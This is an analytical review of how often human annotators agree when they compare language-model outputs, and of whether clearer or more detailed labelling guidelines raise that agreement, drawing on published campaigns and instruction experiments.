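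The responses were probably also harder to tell apart. For more than a third of the comparisons in the dataset that supplied the sample, the researchers used a reward model to pick out good responses, usually from 16 candidates, before anyone saw them. Two responses that both passed this filter are likely to be closer in quality than two taken at random. The dataset also mixed two opposite tasks, choosing the more helpful response and choosing the more harmful one.

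The annotator in this campaign was also the user. A person who has asked for help planning a trip knows which suggestion they can use, while a researcher who reads the conversation later has to guess. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect information that only the annotator had, which guidelines can't supply. In Stiennon's campaign, by contrast, annotators and researchers all read the same post.

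The researchers suspected that their 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because the reward model predicted annotators' choices several percentage points less accurately on these than on the full test set. If the sample was unusually difficult, 63 percent understates agreement across the whole campaign. But the team had already removed the weakest preferences, which should have raised the rate.

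Bai and colleagues do not discuss how often two researchers agreed on the same comparisons. This is the most useful missing figure because it would show how much of the disagreement came from the task. Suppose two researchers agreed 73 percent of the time. If errors are independent, this implies that each picked the better response 84 percent of the time, and annotators who picked it 69 percent of the time would match the researchers on 63 percent of comparisons. But agreement would also be 63 percent if the task were harder and researchers and annotators alike picked the better response about 75 percent of the time. Better instructions might help in the first case, but in the second, annotators already judge as well as the people who wrote the instructions.

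The campaign's instructions told annotators that lying is not helpful, and a sample comment on the linked page marked down an answer for pointing to a website that the model had probably invented. Annotators still often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Bai and colleagues remark that this is one of the simplest lies to catch, and that they had not expected much fact-checking. Some annotators may never have opened the linked page, and others may have read it but found that clicking every link took too long, and a longer page would not solve either problem.

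### Screened and unscreened annotators for InstructGPT

Of the evaluation instructions published for these campaigns, InstructGPT's give the most explicit advice on conflicts between criteria. Stiennon and colleagues told annotators that there were no firm rules for such conflicts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined helpful, truthful and harmless, gave examples of each, and said that a more truthful and harmless output should usually rank above a more helpful one. Annotators could rank the more helpful output first only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the request did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators were to judge which was more likely to harm the user, and to mark a tie if the task left this unclear. The instructions still ended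 by asking annotators to use their best judgment.

Before hiring annotators, the researchers screened candidates. They measured how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive texts, meaning those likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and when ranking outputs. They also scored candidates' written answers to delicate requests and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on both flagging and ranking, but made the final selection subjectively. The annotators they hired agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time.

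To check whether the model's outputs pleased only the people who had trained it, the researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, almost five points more than the screened group, although screening should have raised agreement. The gap is more than four standard errors by the published margins, but those margins may be too narrow because the 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine outputs are not independent of each other.

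Screening alone could have raised agreement by several points. Suppose candidates' true agreement with the researchers averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of five points, and the researchers keep everyone who scores at least 75 percent on a test of 100 comparisons. About 23 percent of candidates pass. Their test scores average 79 percent, but some passed by luck, and their true agreement averages about 75 percent. Screening has raised agreement by about five points without any training. A campaign that reported the test scores would appear to have gained nine points.

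That calculation concerns agreement with the researchers, whereas the InstructGPT rates measure agreement between annotators. Two annotators can each match the researchers 75 percent of the time but disagree with them on different items. The researchers also wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive material about many groups, and hiring for varied knowledge might lower agreement within the team.

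The two groups may also have judged different material under different rules. Annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and the published advice on conflicts between these criteria comes from the evaluations. Held-out annotators supplied no training data, so their rate presumably comes from evaluations. These included comparisons between very unequal models. For example, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. Most training comparisons used outputs from models fine-tuned only on written demonstrations, which were probably closer in quality. It is unclear from the passage reporting the two rates which comparisons either came from, or how the researchers counted ties, which they encouraged.

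If the agreement rate for training annotators comes from training data, the higher rate for held-out annotators would be equally consistent with explicit priorities raising agreement and with unequal outputs being easier to compare.

The researchers also asked annotators, in a voluntary and anonymous survey, whether the instructions were clear. Of the 19 who replied, 11 strongly agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, and the other eight agreed. Yet annotators in the same campaign made different choices on more than a quarter of comparisons. They may have felt sure of the instructions while interpreting them differently, or they may have understood them the same way but weighed the answers differently. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that annotators' sense of clarity is a poor predictor of how much they will agree.

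### Short instructions and high agreement

Wang and colleagues trained the Tülu models, a set of open language models, on public datasets and compared them with ChatGPT and with each other. Annotators first marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request, contained no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then said which of the two answers was more helpful. The guidelines did not rank the criteria or include a rule for conflicts, and the annotators agreed 72 percent of the time. Stiennon's annotators agreed at the same rate, and InstructGPT's annotators agreed at almost the same rate.

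The choice of annotators and answer pairs probably explains much of this result. All 18 annotators were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, so they may have had similar expectations. The paired answers came from different systems, in one case from two versions of Tülu with 65 billion and 7 billion parameters. Marking each answer as acceptable or not may also have raised agreement, since accepting one answer and rejecting the other nearly settles the preference. The half-point rule for ties raised the rate further.

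Annotators with a shared background can still disagree. The experts whom Hwang and colleagues recruited in 2026 agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time on long research reports. These reports take far longer to read than a chat answer, and one expert may care about an omission that another would overlook. The result is not evidence that agreement has risen since 2022, although guidelines have generally grown longer. A better comparison would need data from the large commercial campaigns of 2025 and 2026, which remain mostly private.

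### Whether the order of the campaigns is evidence

Three campaigns report agreement between annotators and the people who wrote the guidelines. Ziegler's campaign had the briefest instructions and a corrected agreement rate of 0.17 on summaries. Bai's had somewhat more guidance, mostly on the linked page, and reached 0.26. Stiennon's had the fullest instructions and reached 0.46 across the training set. This is the order one would expect if detail raised agreement, but three campaigns would fall into it by chance one time in six.

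The three campaigns rank in the same order by contact between researchers and annotators as by written detail. Ziegler's researchers worked with annotators through Scale, Bai's were in regular touch with theirs, and Stiennon's also gave individual feedback. Because written detail and contact rise together across only three campaigns, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects on agreement.

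Agreement between annotators was 0.44 in Wang's campaign, which asked the simplest question, and also 0.44 in Stiennon's, which used six criteria. The InstructGPT annotators, who had the longest instructions, reached 0.45 if they had been screened and 0.55 if they had not. Only Ziegler's rate is clearly lower, and it depends most on the conversion from four options to two. These rates undermine the claim that annotators need long instructions to agree about 72 percent of the time. They do not rule out an effect of five or even ten points from better instructions, because selection, closer outputs or a different way of counting ties could hide one that large.

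Changes within a single campaign would be better evidence, and two of these teams made such changes. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when annotators found them confusing or inconsistent, and Stiennon and colleagues say their procedures became more rigorous as the project went on. Neither paper reports agreement before and after a revision. To watch for drift, Stiennon's team included comparisons between the same model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and the share of people who preferred the human-written ones stayed roughly constant. That share can stay the same even if individuals agree more or less often about particular pairs.

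A campaign that already draws 10 to 20 percent of each person's work from a shared pool, as Stiennon's did, could measure the effect of a revision to its guidelines with little extra work. It would need to record the date of each label and keep the people, the models and the treatment of ties the same for a few weeks before and after the change. Because annotators would also improve with practice, half of them would need to keep using the old instructions for a while for comparison.

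## Which disagreements clearer instructions can remove

Two annotators may choose different outputs for several reasons, which an agreement rate does not distinguish. They may interpret a criterion differently or weight the criteria differently. One may miss an error or lack the knowledge to recognise it. They may have different tastes, or the outputs may be nearly equal in quality. Written guidelines can help most with unclear criteria and differing weights, but they can do little about missed errors and almost nothing about near-equal outputs. On matters of taste, they can produce agreement only by replacing the annotators' preferences with the researchers'.

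### Unclear criteria

Published guidelines are often easy to misread. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched 3,233 papers from three leading language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 papers that concerned human evaluation, only 202 released their guidelines. These papers contained 227 sets of guidelines, averaging about 250 words. Trained students checked them for eight types of flaw and found at least one in 77 percent of the sets.

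The most common flaws were ambiguous task definitions and rating scales without clear criteria. One set of guidelines asked annotators to choose the image caption that was more "descriptive and/or figurative". An annotator who values exact description and one who values metaphor can both follow that instruction and choose different captions. Adding a sentence that says which quality matters more would fix this.

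Numbers can make guidelines look more precise than they are. Under another set of guidelines, annotators were to score how closely two texts matched in meaning, deducting 5 to 10 points for a "mild" error and 30 for a "significant" one. The students marked both the task definition and the rating scale as unclear. The example of a mild error was a wrong pronoun, which can change who did what to whom.

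The survey covers flaws in the text of guidelines, and Ruan and colleagues did not measure how much these flaws reduce agreement. They also counted excessive rigidity as a flaw, and found it more often in guidelines they generated with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

Annotators still disagree often when guidelines avoid most of these flaws. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* define each criterion and explain what to do when the criteria conflict. The annotators had at least a master's degree and had to match the researchers on at least 80 percent of practice pairs before starting. Two annotators agreed on only 71.4 percent of the 5,651 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two annotators, was 0.43.

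### Different weights on the same criteria

Suppose two annotators, Maria and Tom, rate two summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy and coverage, and Maria's scores match Tom's. Maria weights accuracy at 0.7 and coverage at 0.3, while Tom does the reverse.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Maria's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Output B | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Maria picks A and Tom picks B even though they agree on every score, so sharper definitions would not help. The two outputs tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, and anyone who gives it more weight picks A. If annotators' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 40 percent would pick A, and two annotators would agree on this pair 52 percent of the time. With the rule "accuracy first, coverage only to break a tie", everyone who gives these scores would pick A.

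The same problem can make one person inconsistent, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they compared flawed summaries themselves. An annotator can be sure about every flaw and still be unsure how much each one matters. If Maria's weight on accuracy drifted between 0.5 and 0.7 from one comparison to the next, she would pick A about half the time. A fixed order of priorities would make her choices more consistent and bring them closer to Tom's.

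That order also makes a value judgement for the annotators. Under Stiennon and colleagues' rubric for rating finished summaries, B's 5 for accuracy could reflect one trivial unsupported detail, while A's 4 for coverage means that it omits at least one important piece of information. "Accuracy first" can therefore favour a summary that omits something important over one that adds something trivial. Tom may still think that B serves readers better, but his label no longer records this. Such labels suit a developer who wants to train a model on the developer's own standard, but not one who wants to learn what people prefer.

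Exceptions can prevent poor choices but bring back disagreement. Under an exception like the one in InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, Maria and Tom would have to decide whether B's three-point lead in coverage was "much" and its two-point deficit in accuracy was "slight".

The research-report guidelines set no fixed weights for the criteria because the researchers wanted to learn how people trade them off against each other. When the criteria conflict, however, annotators must put alignment with the query first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. People reveal their trade-offs in exactly these cases, so the order may hide some of what the researchers hoped to observe.

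### Missed errors and missing knowledge

Suppose Tom follows "accuracy first" but overlooks the unsupported detail in B and gives it 7 for accuracy. The outputs tie on accuracy, so he picks B for its coverage. Maria notices the detail and picks A. Both follow the rule, but they disagree just as they did without it. Tom would still pick B if he used Maria's weights, because he would give B a total of 7.0 and A a total of 6.1.

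Guidelines can help here by requiring annotators to check each claim against the source or open every link before they choose. Annotators may not spend the time, as the dead links in Bai's campaign suggest. When annotators lack the knowledge to judge a pair, the research-report guidelines let them mark it as "outside expertise", and the researchers then give it to someone else. Reassigning the pair may do more good than a longer explanation of accuracy.

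Talking to another annotator can also reveal a missed error. The researchers on Stiennon's project agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 percent on the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 percent of the time.

An agreement rate is useful because it estimates how often a second person, working alone, would reach the same answer. The 95 percent figure doesn't estimate this, because each researcher had learned through discussion what the other thought and why, so their two answers were closer to one joint decision. The figure also doesn't show whether one researcher pointed out a real error, both settled on which criterion mattered more, or one simply gave way. To find out whether the discussions had given them a shared standard, the researchers would have had to judge new comparisons separately.

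### Taste and ambiguous requests

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, saying which response they preferred and how strongly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the scores.

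They counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had declared a tie or only a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The last column of the table lists what guidelines could settle for each category.

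| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What guidelines could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | A preferred length |
| Format | 20% | 32% | When to use lists and headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Very little |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Which reader to assume |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | How to treat ambiguity, but not what the user meant |
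| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | What the model should decline |
| Claims that the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% | When the model should attempt an answer |
| An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% | Which requests deserve an answer |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | What a good refusal contains |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | How much an error matters once someone notices it |

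Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They estimate that factors such as length, technical level and ambiguous requests influence more than 75 percent of disagreements. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as hesitation between similar responses.

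Their method probably overstates the role of taste, however. They excluded pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, which removed many essentially random disagreements. None of the ten categories covers a careless choice. Two responses almost always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reason can usually find one even if the annotator barely read the responses. It would help to know how often responses differ as much in length when annotators agree.

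Firmer guidelines could still remove many of the identified disagreements. If annotators had to prefer the shorter of two equally complete answers, fewer would disagree about length, but their labels would no longer show how much detail people want. A rule is easier to justify for refusals, because a developer has to decide what its model will refuse, whatever individual annotators think.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that researchers should reduce disagreement caused by inattention, mistakes and unclear instructions. They would keep disagreement that comes from differences in experience and belief because it is informative, particularly when the task is to recognise something like sexist or political language. They warn against trying to define such concepts exhaustively, and cite a study that classified television programmes by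 violence. The researchers achieved high agreement, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* alongside the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Agreement also varies by subject under the same guidelines. In the research-report data, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. If annotators chose each option equally often, the figures for law and the arts correspond to about 75 and 67 percent agreement. The researchers attribute the difference to law being easier to verify and the arts more subjective, but differences in quality between the paired reports could also contribute. By that estimate, annotators disagreed on about a quarter of pairs even in law, so taste in the arts can explain only part of the disagreement across the dataset.

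For quality control, the researchers reviewed any batch of labels with a kappa below 0.4. A batch of mostly arts questions would probably fall below that threshold even if the annotators had judged it as carefully as any other.

### Outputs of nearly equal quality

The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed least when comparing two summaries from the same model, sampled at a setting that makes the wording more random. They agreed most when one summary came from an earlier model and the other from the person who wrote the post. The same people applied the same criteria throughout, so the 15-point difference in agreement came from the pairs. If their errors were independent, each researcher picked the better summary about 77 percent of the time on the hardest pairs and 89 percent on the easiest.

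Close pairs are useful for training, so campaigns cannot simply avoid them. The research-report data include only the two best candidate reports for each query, on the reasoning that a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model little about finer differences. Agreement is likely to be lower when pairs are chosen this way, however well the guidelines are written.

Allowing ties lets annotators say when neither output is better, but it can add noise. In pilot studies for the research-report data, ties were concentrated in borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the dataset. The researchers therefore ruled out ties and used the majority label of at least three people.

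An arbitrary rule, such as always choosing the shorter of two equally good outputs, would raise agreement more, because annotators would rarely disagree once they had recognised the outputs as equal. But the labels would contain no more information about quality, and the reward model would learn to favour short answers. Several independent labels are more informative, since a four-to-three split is evidence that the outputs are close.

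### Telling the causes apart

Judging the cause of a disagreement from the outputs alone is unreliable. Three of the researchers on *Diverging Preferences* independently assigned causes to the same 50 disagreements from MultiPref and 50 from HelpSteer2. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

It would be easier to tell which disagreements clearer instructions can remove if annotators gave more than a choice. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, an ambiguous instruction or a personal judgment. Annotators could also score each criterion separately on a shared set of pairs. If two people give the same scores but choose different outputs, they probably weigh the criteria differently, and a priority rule might help. If their accuracy scores differ, the researchers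 can point out the suspected error to the person who gave the higher score. Someone who then lowers the score had probably missed the error, while someone who sees it but keeps the score may be reading the criterion differently. Researchers could also give people the same pairs again a few weeks later to measure how often they disagree with themselves. Sharper definitions may not reduce that disagreement if the outputs are nearly equal.

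## Experiments that gave people different instructions

The most direct way to measure the effect of clearer instructions is to have comparable groups of people judge the same items under different instructions. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for comparisons of language-model outputs by varying the length, examples or criteria of the guidelines and measuring agreement between people. Claims that more detailed guidelines raise agreement on preferences are therefore based on annotation campaigns that changed several things at once, or on experiments with other tasks.

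In those experiments, people labeled hate speech, outlined surgical instruments and checked whether a response met a list of requirements. Detailed instructions helped a great deal in some experiments and made no difference in others.

### Hate speech under three sets of instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in Britain to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

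| Group | Question and guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | Whether the annotator personally feels that the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, meaning that it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | Whether the post meets the criteria, with a link to full guidelines and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

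The short definition did not improve agreement, while the detailed guidelines reduced disagreement by about three quarters compared with the short definition. The groups given the short definition and no definition also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given little guidance rely on their own views, even when asked about criteria.

The agreement percentages are similar to those from preference campaigns, but the kappas are lower because the labels are unbalanced. The published figures imply that one of the two labels made up around 80 percent of the answers in every group, so people guessing at those rates would agree on about two posts in three. Agreement of 74 percent is therefore only slightly above chance here, whereas the 73 percent in Stiennon's campaign was well above it.

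The detailed criteria may not account for all of the gain, because the group that received them also read a sentence saying that the researchers wanted objective judgments. The short-definition group's prompt did not include that sentence, which alone may have persuaded some people to stop voting on their feelings. The researchers had also chosen only posts that had split an earlier set of annotators two to one. A random sample of posts would have left less room for improvement, because clear cases produce high agreement under almost any instructions.

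An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a short definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 people, randomly assigning each person to one of two surveys. The 25 who completed the first saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the 31 who completed the second saw no definition. Each person said whether the tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

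The definition did change some answers. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6 percent of the tweets, compared with 17.6 percent among those who did not, and they almost always gave the same answer about banning a tweet as about whether it was hate speech. They had evidently read the rule and accepted its purpose, but they still disagreed about which tweets broke it. Ross and colleagues give the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of a generalisation that may be unfair but is not clearly hate speech. Twitter's rule prohibits attacking people for characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, but its wording leaves unclear whether such a sentence is an attack.

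The experiment used only 20 tweets, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Familiarity with the definitions does not seem to have been enough for high agreement either. Six of the researchers, who knew the published definitions, had labelled a larger set of tweets in pairs and reached an alpha of 0.38.

### Longer text and example pictures

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. Most expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their labels. The researchers then tested this by having annotators outline the medical instruments in images from keyhole surgery.

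The study compared three versions of the instructions. The shortest had 168 words and described the most common cases. The second had 446 words and added counterexamples and unusual cases, such as text printed over the image. The third had 961 words and added pictures with markings and captions. Four labelling companies and workers on Mechanical Turk annotated the same 234 images under each version, with four annotations per image from each provider. The 864 participants each worked under only one version. The researchers did not screen workers on the task or answer their questions about the instructions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the document better than a preference campaign could if its annotators can ask questions in office hours and a chat room.

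Rädsch and colleagues measured how well each outline overlapped with a reference outline, and counted a severe error when the overlap was zero. They did not measure agreement between annotators. The 446-word instructions produced no statistically significant improvement over the 168-word ones. Severe errors rose by a median of 0.4 percent across the five providers.

The version with pictures reduced severe errors at every provider, by between 14 and 52 percent compared with the longer text. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those under the shortest instructions, so a one in three chance of a severe error would fall to about 16 percent. Most of the gain came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, pictures did not help them trace it more accurately.

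The third version added pictures, but it also had more than twice as many words as the second. The extra words probably mattered less than the pictures, since the previous increase in length brought no improvement, but some of the added text may have helped. Each provider also worked through the versions in the same order, with at least ten days between them, so the results could reflect changes in who was available to work.

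The choice of annotators mattered more than the choice of instructions. The odds of a severe error were 91% lower for a company's annotators than for Mechanical Turk workers. However, the comparison was not randomized, the two groups used different software, and a labelling company that employed the lead researcher paid for the annotations.

Adding text to the instructions made a large difference for hate speech and none for surgical images, perhaps because annotators were making different kinds of mistakes. The people labelling tweets could see every word but disagreed about what counted as hate speech, which a written rule can settle. Anyone can understand that a surgical instrument needs an outline, but spotting one in shadow takes practice, and a picture shows what to look for better than a paragraph does. In comparisons of model outputs, an unclear priority between accuracy and coverage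 resembles the hate speech problem, and an overlooked false claim resembles the surgical image problem.

### Checklists in place of a single score

Researchers can also make guidelines more detailed by breaking one judgment into several smaller ones. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) did this for instruction following, meaning whether a response does what the user asked. Experts wrote a set of yes/no questions for each of 500 instructions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long and whether the summary has two sentences. A response that misses a requirement even slightly gets a no on that question.

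To test whether the questions raise agreement, the researchers had three language-technology experts judge five models' responses to 50 of the instructions in two ways. The experts first scored each response from 1 to 5, using a short description of every level. They then answered the yes/no questions, and the share of yes answers became the score. From each set of scores, the researchers determined which response in a pair was better, or whether the two were equal, and calculated Fleiss' kappa for the three experts on these results.

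| | Score from 1 to 5 | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy instructions | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard instructions | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

This is the clearest evidence that decomposition can increase people's agreement on how to rank model outputs. It also shows that defining the levels of a scale does not guarantee much agreement, since the experts had definitions for all five scores and their agreement was still only 0.284. Qin and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain was particularly large on the hard instructions, but their results show a larger gain on the easy ones. With 25 instructions of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

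Some of the gain may have come from practice. The experts always gave the overall score first, so that the checklist questions would not influence it, and had already read and judged every response when they reached the checklist. Having a second group use only the checklist would have avoided both the practice effect and any influence of the questions on the overall score.

The checklist also leaves out some of what an expert might notice, so two responses that meet every requirement tie even when one is better written. Easy instructions had fewer than three questions each on average, so ties were probably common. Experts who agree on many ties can reach a respectable kappa without agreeing on which response is better. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess truthfulness or harmlessness, and that some requirements remain subjective, such as whether a hotel questionnaire is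 "helpful".

High agreement on the questions does not always lead to high agreement on the comparison. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each of the same questions, and their majority labels matched the experts' 84 percent of the time. Yet the workers placed two models' responses in the same order as the experts, counting ties as an order, in only 51.6 percent of cases, and in the opposite order in 13.7 percent. If two responses each meet five of six requirements, a single wrong answer turns the tie into a win.

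Human raters of student writing showed the opposite pattern in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), where they scored answers to economics and medicine tasks on separate criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the 31 criteria in economics and 32 of the 72 in medicine. Raters often agreed more on the sum of the scores than on the individual criteria. This was not an experiment on instructions, but it suggests that smaller questions aren't always easier to agree on. Anyone can check whether each review is one sentence long, but most criteria for good writing can't be checked so easily.

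A total can be more reliable than its parts because errors cancel out. Suppose that *m* criteria all reflect the same underlying quality, that two raters' scores on any one criterion correlate at *r*, and that their errors are independent. The correlation between their totals is then

$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

If raters' scores correlate at 0.4 on each of six criteria, their totals correlate at 0.8. The gain in agreement shrinks if a rater is unusually strict on every criterion, since those errors add up. It also depends on adding the scores by a fixed rule instead of leaving annotators to weigh the criteria themselves.

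### Good and bad rubrics for the same pairs

An appendix to *RubricBench* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a preference campaign. The benchmark contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, each with a checklist that experts wrote for its prompt. Two experienced annotators chose the better response in 100 of these pairs, once with the experts' checklists and once with checklists that Google's Gemini model had generated. Their choices matched the benchmark's 92 percent of the time with the experts' checklists and 61 percent with Gemini's, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

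The gap is too large to be due to chance, and examples from the benchmark suggest how it arises. One user asks for code that converts any database query from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The experts' checklist requires the response to admit this and state which cases it covers. The generated checklist requires particular software libraries, so it favours a response that claims to do everything. Another user asks how much they will save, giving a sum of money and a number of years but no interest rate. The experts want the model to ask for the rate, while the generated checklist rewards arithmetic with an invented rate. Both generated checklists are detailed and easy to apply, but they lead a careful annotator to choose the worse response.

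The researchers do not report how often the two annotators agreed. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 85 percent of pairs when each was right 92 percent of the time, and on 52 percent when each was right 61 percent of the time. But annotators who share a checklist are unlikely to make independent errors, because two people who follow the same misleading criteria will make the same wrong choice. Agreement under the generated checklists could therefore have been almost as high as under the experts'.

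The experiment had no group that judged without a checklist, so it cannot show whether the experts' checklists made people more accurate or Gemini's made them less accurate. The experts' checklists and the benchmark's answers also come from the same project, so a high match between them partly reflects their shared origin.

Generating checklists is attractive because every prompt needs a new one. *RubricBench* assesses five generation methods, including TICK, which Cook and colleagues proposed in 2024. TICK produced an average of 6.3 criteria per prompt. These covered 26 percent of the criteria in the experts' checklists, and 74 percent of TICK's criteria matched none of the experts'. For the other four methods, the unmatched share was between 54 and 76 percent. A language model did the matching under a strict definition, and its judgments agreed with a human check of 200 criteria 79 percent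 of the time. Some unmatched criteria may be sensible, but an annotator given such a checklist would mostly be applying standards that the experts did not list.

Two other studies gave people different kinds of rubric but did not measure how instructions change agreement on the same output. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares people's choices between outputs with their rubric scores, but its annotators judged different outputs from one another. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) had some people rate with a single overall rubric and others with separate criteria, but it focuses on how closely language-model judges matched them.

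### The format and wording of the question

Researchers can also change the question while keeping the written criteria the same. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task. The 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate computer science course, judged each pair in two formats at different times. In one, they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. Two people judged every item.

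Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept the instructions generic. Annotators rated "quality" without being given a definition, although a one-hour training session included examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts. To compare the formats, the researchers treated the response with the higher rating as preferred and equal ratings as no preference.

| | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
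|---|---|---|
| Same answer (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or exactly one annotator had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Half a point when exactly one annotator had no preference | 70% | 70% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The first two rows favour different formats. Direct choice produces more exact matches but also more outright contradictions, because separate ratings leave more cases in which one person has a preference and the other has none. The third and fourth rows follow from the first two. The formats score equally under the half-point rule that Wang and colleagues used for Tülu. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common assumption that people agree more readily on choices than on ratings.

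The formats did change individual answers. Each person's direct choice exactly matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60 percent of the time, barely more often than two different people's direct choices matched each other. Part of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the researchers could not measure because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format.

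The items that annotators disagreed on most were also largely different in each format. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be about 0.11 if disagreement fell on items at random, so some items were difficult in both formats, but most were not. With only two annotators per item, one careless answer can make an easy item look contentious. Even so, the low overlap makes it risky to set aside "ambiguous" pairs after collecting judgments in only one format.

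Rewording instructions without changing their content can also shift agreement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelancers scored answers under randomly paired versions of the same instructions, with at least three people labeling each of 650 items. The study reports a kappa of 0.80 for human consistency under rewording, with a change of 0.07. It also cites earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

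A trial that compares one short set of guidelines with one long set could therefore find a difference of 0.07 to 0.09 for reasons unrelated to length. Researchers would need to test several wordings of each version to separate the effect of length from that of wording. None of the experiments on hate speech, surgical images or checklists did this. The gains from detailed hate-speech criteria and from the yes/no questions are far larger than the rewording effect, but a gain of a few points in a preference campaign would not be.

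### Which kinds of detail helped, and whether preferences would respond

The experiments used different measures, so the sizes of their effects are comparable only in rough terms.

| Change in instructions | Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short definition instead of personal opinion | Röttger and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria instead of a short definition | Röttger and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.15 | 0.78 |
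| 446 words instead of 168 | Rädsch and colleagues | Severe errors | No significant change | |
| Example pictures and further text | Rädsch and colleagues | Odds of a severe error, relative to the 168-word version | 1 | 0.37 |
| Yes/no questions instead of a score from 1 to 5 | Qin and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Experts' checklists instead of generated ones | *RubricBench* | Accuracy | 61% | 92% |
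| A direct choice instead of two ratings | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

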